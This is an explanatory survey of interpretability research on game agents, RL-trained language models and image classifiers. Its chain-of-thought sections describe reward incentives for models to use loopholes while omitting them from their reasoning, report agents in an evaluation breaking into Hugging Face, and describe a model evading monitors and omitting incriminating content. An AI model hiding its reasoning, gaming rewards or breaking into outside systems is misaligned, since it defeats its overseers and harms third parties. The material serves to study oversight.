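The researchers chose everything the decoders were trained to predict. They picked buildings, kills, gold and places because Dota 2 players think in those terms. Like McGrath and colleagues' chess probes, the decoders would have missed anything else that shapes the agent's play.

While investigating a failed alteration, a team member found by accident that setting 128 of the network's learned numbers to zero made it play better, winning about 55% of games against the unaltered version. The numbers were left over from an abandoned experiment in which the developers told the agent how much its heroes shared their rewards, and had since been the same in every game. Changing them in random directions always made the agent worse. Berner and colleagues think training missed the improvement because it increased wins without increasing the other rewards.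 They don't know why zero is special, even though they had access to every weight and had spent months working on the network.

The agent's defeats might have been more revealing than its victories. OpenAI let the public play against it for four days in April 2019, partly to find out whether creative opponents could exploit it consistently. It lost 42 of 7,257 games, and 29 of the 3,193 teams beat it. The reported win rate of 99.4% includes 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, sometimes before play had properly begun. Without those, it lost about 1% of the remaining 4,117 games.

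At least some of the 29 teams won more than once, perhaps because they had found a reliable weakness like KataGo's, or perhaps because they were very good. Berner and colleagues don't describe how the teams won, and neither paper reports what the decoders forecast during those games. If the decoders still gave OpenAI Five a high chance of winning shortly before it lost, the defeats would show where both the agent and its decoders go wrong.

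### Agents that capture flags

DeepMind had probed another team of agents the year before. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Each team tries to take the flag from the other's base and carry it home, and players can tag opponents to send them back to their own base. The map changes from game to game. Each agent receives only its game points and an 84-by-84-pixel colour picture of what is in front of it, so it has to work out where the flags and other players are.

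The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the agent has the flag. They posed each question for five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which made 200 questions. Then they trained a linear probe for each question on 4.5 million moments of play. A probe's score was the chance that it gave a higher output for a random "yes" moment than for a random "no" moment, so guessing scores 50%. For whether both flags were lying away from their bases, the probe scored 91% on the full agent and 70% on a simpler agent trained by self-play.

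| | OpenAI Five | Capture the Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Input | About 16,000 facts about the game | Pixels and game points |
| Decoder | Small network with several layers | Linear probe |
| How far ahead | Up to minutes | Little more than a second at most |
| Compared with | Earlier versions of the agent | Earlier versions, a simpler agent and an untrained network |
| Intervention on the hidden state | None reported | None reported |

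Jaderberg and colleagues used simpler probes and an untrained network for comparison, so they have stronger evidence that the information they decoded came from training. But questions about the next second can't reveal a long-term plan. Neither study shows that an agent uses the information the researchers decoded.

Some single units in the network were very informative, including one that was active only when the agent's teammate held a flag. This information was spread over many units after 45,000 training games but concentrated in one by about 200,000. A unit counted as highly selective if it alone indicated whether a condition was true with at least 97% accuracy. That is difficult for a condition that is true half the time but easy for one that is almost never true, because a unit that always indicated "no" would qualify. The paper doesn't report how switching off the unit affects the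 agent's play, although one of its authors, Ari Morcos, had found that selective units in image classifiers often matter little.

The researchers did intervene on the agents' abilities. The agents hit 80% of the opponents they tried to tag, compared with 48% for people, which might have explained their success. When the researchers discarded enough successful tags to reduce the agents' accuracy to the human level, the agents still won more often than people did. In a later summary, *Capture the Flag* (2019), DeepMind's researchers reported that strong human players won only 21% of their games against agents with a built-in delay of about a quarter of a second. These experiments rule out the explanation that the agents' skill came entirely from fast and accurate tagging, but they don't identify what else it came from.

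People also learned to predict the agents by watching them. Two professional games testers played against a pair of agents on one complicated map that the agents hadn't trained on. They studied the agents' usual routes, drew maps and worked out how to capture flags while avoiding those routes. After six hours, they could beat the agents consistently. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of the time. Their understanding was narrow and used nothing from inside the network, but it let them beat the agents on a fixed map, which none of the 200 probe results enabled anyone to do.

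Deeper studies of OpenAI Five, or of other agents that play team games at this scale, are hard to find, but researchers have examined other kinds of large agents. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) is an exploratory analysis of VPT, an agent that plays Minecraft. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses how to interpret teams of trained networks directly. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies language models trained to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. It uses sparse autoencoders and a language model that summarises the games, because the summaries can reveal changes of strategy that are hard to detect from activations alone. The summariser can draw on the words Diplomacy players use to negotiate, whereas the five copies of OpenAI Five exchanged no words.

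## Are language models trained by reinforcement learning harder to read?

Language models can describe what they are doing in words, unlike agents for Atari, Sokoban or Dota 2. Many are also far larger than OpenAI Five, and developers now use reinforcement learning to train them to solve hard problems and operate software. Researchers can study these models' activations, as with any other agent, and can also read what the models write before they act.

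### From predicting text to earning rewards

A language model is first trained to predict human writing, a stage called pretraining. Given some text, it outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training raises the probability of the token that came next. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model is the policy, the text so far is the observation, and the next token is the action. Developers first rewarded the kinds of answers that people preferred. They later added rewards based on checks that a program can run, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct.

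In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls that in mid-2023 the company became confident it could scale up the training of models that form their own chains of thought. A chain of thought is text that a model writes for itself before it answers. If the answer is rewarded, training makes the text that led to it more likely. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers OpenAI's flagship model, the company's models learn in this way to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. When a model can use tools, some of the text it writes is commands, such as one to open a web page, and it receives the results as text.

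Game agents like the Sokoban one start from random weights, so all their skill comes from training on the game. A language model has already learned a great deal in pretraining when reinforcement learning begins, so a full explanation of its behaviour would have to cover both stages. Researchers have made more progress explaining what reinforcement learning changes, because they can compare the model before and after it.

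### How much of the network changes?

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers, only 6% to 15% were unchanged.

The researchers then repeated the reinforcement learning from the same starting point, but froze every weight that had not changed in the first run. In two experiments with different algorithms, 94% and 90.5% of the final weights matched those from the first run, and all of them matched under a looser tolerance. The new models did as well or better on every test.

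This seems helpful for studying what reinforcement learning did, but the number of changed weights can still be large. In one model with 70 billion weights, the 4.8% that changed come to more than 3 billion. The changes were also spread across nearly all of the network, and they were nearly full-rank, so a few simple patterns couldn't reproduce the table of changes to a layer. Mukherjee and colleagues note that other researchers have forced the changes to be low-rank and still got competitive results. As with Li and colleagues' digit networks, a change with a short description can be good enough, even though ordinary training doesn't find it.

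The number of unchanged weights also depends on how computers store them. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that the usual 16-bit format rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight. A weight of 0.5 therefore stays at 0.5 unless training moves it by about 0.002, and reinforcement learning usually takes very small steps. The paper cites a finding that the effect disappears when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) agrees that rounding exaggerates the effect, but argues that reinforcement learning also tends to avoid changing the weights that contribute most to a layer's main patterns. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) adds that more weights change as training continues. The share of changed weights is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has learned.

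### What the training strengthens

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked at features instead of weights. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on maths problems and saved 13 versions of it along the way. A separate sparse autoencoder for each version would have produced a separate list of features, with no way to match them up. They therefore trained a single one on activations from all the versions together, and measured how much each feature f changed by

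Δ_f = ā_f(T) − ā_f(0)

where ā_f is the feature's average activation, 0 is the original model and T is the last version.

Only about ten features changed substantially, and the largest changes were in the last layers. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the start of a new step. Those that grew weaker responded to the things and units in a problem or to connecting phrases. Reinforcement learning seemed mainly to change how the model laid out its work.

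The reward partly explains this, because an answer earned it only if it was correct and inside a required wrapper, such as a pair of tags. In one problem about DVDs, the original model worked out the right answer, 7, but left out the tags. The trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and added them. Du and colleagues therefore scored correctness and format separately. They also steered the original model by adding the strengthened features to its activations, without further training.

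| | Original model | Original model, steered | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and in the wrapper | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Correct in any format | 27.5% | 33.3% | 30.8% |
| Used the wrapper | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

Steering reproduced at least the "around 80%" of training's effect that the abstract reports. Most of that effect was on format. The differences in the middle row are small enough to be due to chance. Doubling the steering strength left almost no correct answers.

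After 2,000 more training steps, the model got 40.8% of arithmetic problems right in any format, up from 30.0%. But it may already have had at least some of that skill. Du and colleagues took 29 school-level problems that a related model solved only after reinforcement learning, and let the version from before reinforcement learning try each one 64 times. It solved all 29 at least once, though with 64 attempts, some of those answers could have been lucky guesses.

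They had less success in explaining the arithmetic itself. Removing a set of arithmetic features reduced the trained model's accuracy on school-level problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features had little effect. The trained model therefore relied on the arithmetic features, but adding them to the original model recovered only about 6 of the 34 percentage points that training had gained. These features stayed active as the trained model wrote but faded in the original, and nobody knows what keeps them active.

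The study achieves decoding and good control over format, but only begins to identify a mechanism for arithmetic. It could also have missed changes, because the sparse autoencoder left about half of the variation in the activations unexplained, and the main measurements came from the end of the prompt, before the model had begun to reason. Models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights also showed stronger formatting features, but the experiments that removed features gave clear results only in the smallest model.

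### An agent that looks for a search box

Language models become harder to study when they act on live websites. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, examined an agent that sometimes tried to use parts of a web page that didn't exist. At each step, it had to choose from a list of available actions. Asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the lists it was given.

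A linear probe could often predict the mistake before the agent wrote any tokens. Given one invented action and one valid one, it ranked them correctly 80% of the time. The researchers then steered the model along a probe's direction as the model began to name its target. At best, this corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. That would reduce invented actions from 326 to about 96 per 1,000, including the spoiled ones.

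But when the researchers presented the same list of actions in a different format, the probe became much less accurate and steering lost much of its effect, so the direction did not represent invented actions in general. They also couldn't find a small group of components responsible for the mistakes. Of their many attempts to strengthen some components and weaken others, the best fixed only 8.9% of the mistakes.

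Jenner and colleagues could make a small change to a chessboard and compare what happened inside the network. Such comparisons are much harder to set up on a website. When Aghzal and colleagues removed the element the agent had chosen from the list, it invented an action in only 38% of cases, and after one step the two runs were no longer comparable. Scrambling the list didn't always affect the agent either, because in about half of the valid steps it had used the same element before and could copy it from the record of its earlier actions.

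Aghzal and colleagues could therefore predict the model's behavior well and control it to a useful degree, but they didn't identify the mechanism behind it. They studied a model that had already been trained, so their results don't show whether reinforcement learning contributed to the mistakes or made them harder to explain. The model was about five times as large as the one in which Du and colleagues got their clearest results, but the open-ended environment seems to have caused at least as much of the difficulty as the model's size did.

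### "Slow" and "fast" in a robot arm

Knowledge from human text can also help researchers understand a model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) studied models that turn a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. These models learned by copying expert demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, but like the web agent, they started as models that had learned from human language.

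Within each layer, part of the calculation is a weighted sum,

FFN(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

where fᵢ(x) is the activation of unit i and wᵢ is a fixed list of numbers that the unit adds to the layer's output. Researchers can convert each wᵢ into a ranking of the tokens it makes more likely. In the language-and-vision model underlying one of the robot models, for example, the top tokens for one unit included "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys". Many units in the robot models still had a recognisable theme, even though the models now output only movements.

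Häon and colleagues picked 10 or 20 units associated with tokens related to speed and held their activations at a fixed value. Over ten simulated tasks, the robot's gripper moved about 28% further on average with "fast" units than with "slow" ones. When a real arm carried a toy penguin to a basket, the "low" units produced the lowest paths, but the "high" units made little difference. In a similar test of speed, only the "slow" units had the intended effect. During the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered model's movements while the researchers recorded what the steered versions would have done, so the result doesn't show how a steered arm would behave over a whole task.

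Steering had more effect than adding a word such as "low" to the instruction. But a label taken from words can hide differences in behaviour. Häon and colleagues warn that one group of units might combine "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a unit's meaning can change between models and tasks. They partly controlled the model but did not explain how it chooses a movement.

### When is written reasoning evidence?

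Most language models are transformers, which pass activations through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. If a calculation needs more steps than there are layers, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back to continue. For example, in a long multiplication, the model may have to write the partial products before it can add them. The written numbers are part of the calculation, and a person can check them.

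Korbak (2025) argues in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* that chains of thought are informative partly because transformers have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and because models struggle to keep information out of their reasoning even when instructed to. Neither reason guarantees that the text is complete. If a problem is easy enough to solve within the model's layers, the model can write a plausible explanation that had no influence on its answer. The web agent's mistakes were often predictable before it wrote anything, so any reasons it gave afterwards might have left out the real cause.

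Reinforcement learning can also remove reasoning that the task doesn't require. In one of Du and colleagues' longer runs, the average response to training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 because the model learned to give only an answer in tags. It still earned a high reward and continued to write solutions of normal length for new problems.

Researchers can test written reasoning much as they test activations, by changing something and seeing what follows. If they alter a number halfway through a written calculation and the final answer changes to match, the answer depends on the text. They can also add a hint to a question. If the hint changes the answer but the reasoning never mentions it, the text is missing a cause of the answer. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, uses three kinds of test for monitorability, which is roughly how well an observer can tell from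 a model's reasoning what it is doing and why. One kind uses interventions like these, and the other two concern the process a model follows and the properties of its output. OpenAI's summary of this work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), describes reading the reasoning as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

### Why rewarding good-looking reasoning can backfire

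A developer who finds a model writing about a loophole might penalise it for doing so. Suppose a model solves 30% of problems honestly, earning 1 point for each, but can always earn the point by using a loophole. The developer subtracts a point whenever a monitor detects a mention of the loophole in the model's reasoning.

| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Solves the problem honestly | 0.3 |
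| Uses the loophole and writes about it | 0 |
| Uses the loophole without writing about it | 1 |

Penalising a model when a monitor flags its reasoning is meant to encourage honest work, but it gives the model an even stronger incentive to leave things out of its reasoning. Korbak cites work by Bowen Baker, a colleague at OpenAI, suggesting that using a monitor in the reward this way makes the reasoning less informative. The pressure can also be indirect. For example, human judges might reward polite and tidy answers, and the same habits could spread to the reasoning. Even without such pressure, Korbak expects that a lot of reinforcement learning might make the text drift away from readable English. Models already use some words in peculiar ways, though he thinks it is unclear how much this hampers monitoring.

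OpenAI has tried to avoid the problem by rewarding results and leaving the reasoning alone. Pachocki explains that the company hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to protect it from pressure to look good. (A secondary reason was to stop others from training their own models on it.)

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) argues more broadly that AI systems that think in human language offer a "unique opportunity for AI safety", because people can check their reasoning for an intent to misbehave, but that this opportunity is fragile. Its co-authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that the paper also asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and that Pachocki co-wrote it.

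### Inferring motives after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. From the break-in alone, one could reasonably guess that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the evaluation, but they might have been trying to find out how the scoring worked.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. Protecting the answers better would do little to deter an agent trying to learn how its work will be scored.

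Written reasoning is especially useful here because the same action can serve either purpose. But a motive inferred from text is still a hypothesis, like the explanations that Atrey and colleagues tested by changing Atari games. Experimenters could test the scoring explanation in a sealed simulation by telling some agents exactly how the scoring works. If the explanation is right, those agents should try to break out far less often than agents that weren't told.

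Pachocki writes that the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but did other things that were out of scope and against the spirit of their training. Knowing only that they broke the rules would therefore be a poor basis for predicting what they would do next.

### Monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

Two months after the break-in, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. It sometimes avoided detection in tests that instructed it to do so.

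The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as calling the decrease "substantial" and reporting it at most output lengths. Some researchers say Astra appears to do less of its reasoning in visible text, which would give a monitor less to read. But if monitorability is lower even when the models write similar amounts, shorter output can't fully explain the decrease.

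OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. It also reports that Astra behaves better overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, fewer flags are weaker evidence of good behaviour if a model is also harder to monitor. OpenAI added a similar caution to the system card six days after release, saying that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable.

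Pachocki expects further trouble and gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely on chains of thought less and less:

1. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so it is harder to leave the reasoning alone.
2. Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
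3. Better pretraining makes models much more capable without any written reasoning.

The last two changes undermine Korbak's 2025 reasons for expecting chains of thought to be informative. A model that can solve harder problems within its layers needs to write out less of its reasoning, and one that can control its reasoning can more easily leave things out. Both changes come with greater capability, so this is some of the most direct evidence for the view that AI becomes less understandable as it advances. But it concerns only the written reasoning. OpenAI did not report whether Astra's internal computations are harder to explain than its predecessor's, and the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that reinforcement learning caused the decline.

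Pachocki thinks the problem can be overcome. He suggests combining written reasoning with monitors that read a network's activations, which would make methods like probing more important as the text becomes less informative. He also compares the study of these systems to neuroscience, where researchers can discover "little mechanisms" but can't fully describe what the whole system does.

Changes to network design could further reduce the need for written reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers several times before writing a token. Several safety researchers worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work towards an industry-wide monitorability standard.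 The Sokoban agent has a similar loop, and researchers could see its plan only by decoding its hidden state.

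## Do larger networks resist explanation more than smaller ones?

The ideal test of whether size itself makes a network harder to explain would compare networks of different sizes that had learned the same task from the same data. The studies closest to this show no consistent effect of size, and a network's design and training seem to matter more. But most of them are about image classifiers and language models, not agents that play games, so their results may not carry over to deep reinforcement learning.

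### A test with nine image classifiers

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared nine image classifiers, from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers had reasons to think that scale would make networks easier to interpret. A larger network has more units, so it could give each feature its own unit instead of having one unit respond to several things. Networks trained on more data also tend to classify images more like people do.

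Over 1,900 people took part online. In each round, a participant saw nine photographs that strongly activate one unit and nine that activate it least. The participant then chose which of two new photographs activates the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers tested at least 84 units from each network and collected answers from 30 people for each unit.

People were right about 80% of the time for every network, and most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. Neither more weights nor more training images improved the score. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, the newest designs, scored lower than GoogLeNet, the oldest. People did worse when they saw images computed to strongly activate a unit instead of example photographs, and with these images their scores were lower for more accurate classifiers.

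Even 80% overstates how easy the units are to understand, because people chose between two photographs that were among those activating the unit most strongly or weakly in the whole collection. When the researchers tested two networks with slightly less extreme photographs, scores dropped sharply, and with computed pictures they were close to chance. People could often recognise what activates a unit most, but they knew much less about how it usually behaves.

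GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, is the network that Olah found easier to interpret than AlexNet. The study is some evidence against the curve he drew, on which networks become clearer as they approach human-level performance. If the curve were right, some of GoogLeNet's more accurate successors should have been easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, but none was. The study doesn't test his comparison with AlexNet, which wasn't among the nine networks.

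The test covers only single units, so a network that spreads clear features over many units could still score badly. It doesn't show how units work together, which we would need to know to explain the network's mechanism. It also doesn't account for the number of units, so a larger network with the same score may leave more of them unexplained. The largest of the nine networks has only 13 times as many weights as the smallest, and it is tiny compared with a modern language model.

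### More accurate networks, less clear units

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that rates how similar two images look to people. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a photograph q and a set of example photographs E. The program calculates

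[s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

where + marks photographs that strongly activate the unit and − marks those that activate it least. The higher the result, the more likely the program is to choose correctly. Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong examples and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45. The result is 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4, so the program would probably choose q⁺.

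The program's scores correlated with people's scores at 0.80 for single units and 0.98 for whole networks. It also predicted which untested units people would find especially easy or hard to interpret.

The researchers then scored the clarity of more than 70 million units in 835 networks. GoogLeNet scored highest, and more accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.55. The clearest units were about equally clear in every network, and most of the difference between networks came from the least clear units.

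They also followed one network, ResNet-50, through training. Its units became much easier to interpret during the first pass through the data, then harder to interpret as its accuracy kept improving. The network's size never changed, so the later decline must have come from what it was learning. The researchers suspect that it first learned simple detectors for colours and shapes and later replaced them with more complicated ones. This supports Yosinski's view that skill requires complex computation, but not measuring that complexity by the number of connections.

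### A flaw in the test

People can pass this test without understanding the unit. If the weak examples suggest that a unit doesn't respond to corn, a participant can rule out a photograph of corn without knowing what the unit does respond to. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by replacing the strong examples with photographs from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Without help from the weak examples, people would then have been right half the time. They were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

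In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. But ResNet-50 was only about 23 points above its new baseline, while the transformer was about 27 points above its own, so the transformer now ranks higher. This weakens the evidence that newer networks are harder to interpret, although Colin and colleagues checked only two of the nine networks. The automated scores may have the same problem, since the program also compares photographs with the weak examples.

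Colin and colleagues designed two new tasks that avoid this problem. In one, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to be active. In the other, they described the feature in words. On the clicking task, a score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The last column shows how closely people's descriptions of the same feature agreed.

| Network | Training | Clicking score | Agreement |
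|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | 71.0 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | Images without labels | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.443 |

Only the comparison between ViT-S and ViT-B shows the effect of size, and ViT-B, the larger network, did better on both measures. The other four networks are about the same size as ViT-B but were trained in broader ways meant to suit them to many tasks. People found their features harder to understand.

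A sample of six is too small to support Colin and colleagues' conclusion that interpretability is unrelated to how well a network performs. The correlation between clicking scores and classification accuracy was −0.48, which isn't statistically significant but doesn't rule out a real relationship. Clicking scores correlated much more strongly, at 0.91, with how concentrated a feature's activity is in one part of an image. DINOv3's training encourages such local features.

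People's confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. They were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, which they located least accurately.

### Why size could hurt, and why it could help

Large networks might be hard to interpret because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. For example, two units can store three features by giving each its own direction, 120 degrees apart:

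a = (1, 0),  b = (−0.5, 0.87),  c = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only a is present, the two activations are 1 and 0. To read a feature, the network multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results. This gives 1 for a and −0.5 for b and c, so ignoring negative results gives the right answer. When a and b are both present, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and a and b each read as 0.5 instead of 1. This error may be acceptable if the two features rarely occur together. But a person who studies one unit at a time will struggle, because every feature except a affects both units.

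*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports the hypothesis that superposition is more severe in larger models because they may store more features this way. But larger models also have more room for features, because random directions overlap less in a space with more dimensions. The typical overlap in n dimensions is about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. Superposition gets worse only if the number of features grows faster than the room for them. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found that units in relatively wide layers tended to be clearer, which suggests that extra room helps, although other differences between layers could explain the result.

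Larger networks may also be harder to explain because they have many more pairs of components that could interact. Pythia-160M, a small language model, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and a feed-forward block. That makes 156 components and about 12,000 pairs. Counted the same way, Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights and 80 layers of 64 heads each, has 5,200 components and about 13.5 million pairs. An explanation of a particular behaviour only has to cover the pairs that matter to it, but researchers have to find those pairs first.

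Researchers have also found models with many independent clusters of components that do exactly the same thing, according to Quanta Magazine, so switching off one cluster may reveal little. Models sometimes use different procedures for variations of the same task, for no apparent reason. A larger model has more room for duplicates and separate procedures, but these findings don't show that it has proportionally more of them.

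Size could help because a stronger network may have cleaner concepts, as Olah proposed, or may have learned from more varied data, as in the diversity hypothesis. Different networks might also learn similar features, in which case explaining one would give researchers a head start on the next. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main components in several Sokoban networks, but those networks all had the same design. Image classifiers whose decisions were more like people's did not have clearer units, but Colin and colleagues found that people understood features better in networks that grouped things into broad categories much as people do.

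Size might also help more in models built to be understood. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that such models became more interpretable, by its measures, as they were trained with more computing power.

### Counting the parts that matter in language models

In language models, researchers can measure how many components a behaviour depends on. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, did this for three sizes of model from each of two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The models had to choose the name that completes a sentence, continue a repeated sequence, and recall facts such as the capital of France. In the first task, for example, if Mary and John are out shopping and John hands someone a mango, the answer is "Mary".

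For each task, Venkatesh removed attention heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until the model had lost 80% of its performance. Fewer removals mean the behaviour depends on fewer heads.

| Model | Choosing the name | Repeated sequence | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | Could not do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
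| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 or 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(The paper gives both figures for the smallest Qwen model's recall of facts.)

The larger models needed slightly more removals on repeated sequences, but the other tasks showed no steady trend. Differences between model families were much larger than differences between sizes. The 7-billion-weight Qwen model depended on fewer heads than much smaller Pythia models.

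Venkatesh attributes this to the design of the attention heads. A head compares "queries" with "keys" to select earlier tokens, then copies information from their "values". Each head in Pythia has its own keys and values, while six or seven heads in Qwen share a set. The families also differ in training data and methods, and Venkatesh concedes that only comparing otherwise identical models could isolate the effect of design.

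Sharing values among heads may also make the counts misleading. Removing one shared set disables every head that uses it, so a single removal can do more damage in Qwen than in Pythia. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both names and facts was in the first layer. That head may provide something that most tasks need, much as many transistors in Jonas and Kording's chip were essential to every game.

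The important heads also moved as models grew. In Qwen, the main head for recalling facts was in the fifth layer of the smallest model and the first layer of the others. Knowing where the important heads are in a small model may therefore be little help in finding them in a larger one, even within the same family.

### A partial explanation of a much larger model

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) took methods developed on small models and applied them to Chinchilla. They studied how the model produces the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question once it has identified that answer.

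The methods worked on such a large model partly because a transformer's final scores for each token are nearly a simple sum. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the outputs of the components, then

scores = U(h₁ + h₂ + …) / R

where U converts activations into a score for each token and R is a scaling factor. With R held fixed, researchers can calculate every component's direct contribution from a single run instead of removing thousands of components one at a time. Just 45 components provided 80% of the total positive contribution to the correct letter. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced the activations of all 45 with those from a different question, Chinchilla usually gave the letter that was right for that other question.

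They pieced together roughly how this part of the model works:

1. Some heads carry information from the text of the correct answer to the end of the prompt.
2. Other heads use that information to find the matching label, such as C.
3. These heads copy the letter and raise its score.
4. Further heads appear to strengthen the result.

The heads in the second step seemed to pick out something like "the third item in the list". Lieberum and colleagues could compress the information these heads use to find the label into three dimensions without hurting performance on ordinary questions. But when they relabelled the answers with random letters, such as O, E, B and P, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the effect. The heads evidently use both the item's place in the list and something specific to the letters A to D.

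Lieberum and colleagues explained part of the mechanism, but their explanation was less reliable outside the situation where they developed it. They also left out the harder question of how Chinchilla determines which answer is right.

The study can't show whether this mechanism is harder to explain in a large model than in a small one. A version of Chinchilla with 7 billion weights named the correct letter 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, compared with 68% for the full model. Larger models often do things that smaller ones can't, which leaves no smaller version of the mechanism to compare.

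### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

In the example of superposition, looking at one unit at a time hides the three features, but their directions are simple. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions from recorded activations. It is a small network trained to do two things:

f = top k of (Wx + b)
x̂ = Df + c

The first line converts the activations x into a much longer list of features f, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The second rebuilds the activations from the remaining features. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make the copy x̂ as close as possible to x. Since only a few features can be active at once, training tends to produce directions that are each useful by themselves. For ViT-B, Colin and colleagues used 7,680 features, ten times the number of activations, and kept only 38 for each patch of an image.

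Researchers then examine what activates a feature and give it a label.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list several problems with this method in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms. Some features never activate, some are duplicates, and some change when training starts from different random numbers. One concept can also split into several features. The number of features found therefore depends partly on the autoencoder, so the 30 million that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet aren't a count of the model's concepts. In a small exploratory test on vision models, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found no systematic difference in clarity between the features and the original units.

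### How circuit tracing works

A list of features doesn't show how a model gets from one to the next. Circuit tracing tries to do this for one prompt at a time:

1. Researchers train a replacement for the model's feed-forward blocks. It works much like a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what a block will output instead of copying what goes in.
2. They run the model on a prompt and record which features of the replacement are active. They also record the errors, meaning whatever the replacement fails to reproduce.
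3. They hold the attention patterns fixed and calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer.
4. They discard the weakest connections, group similar features and draw the rest as a graph.
5. They change features in the original model to test whether the graph is right.

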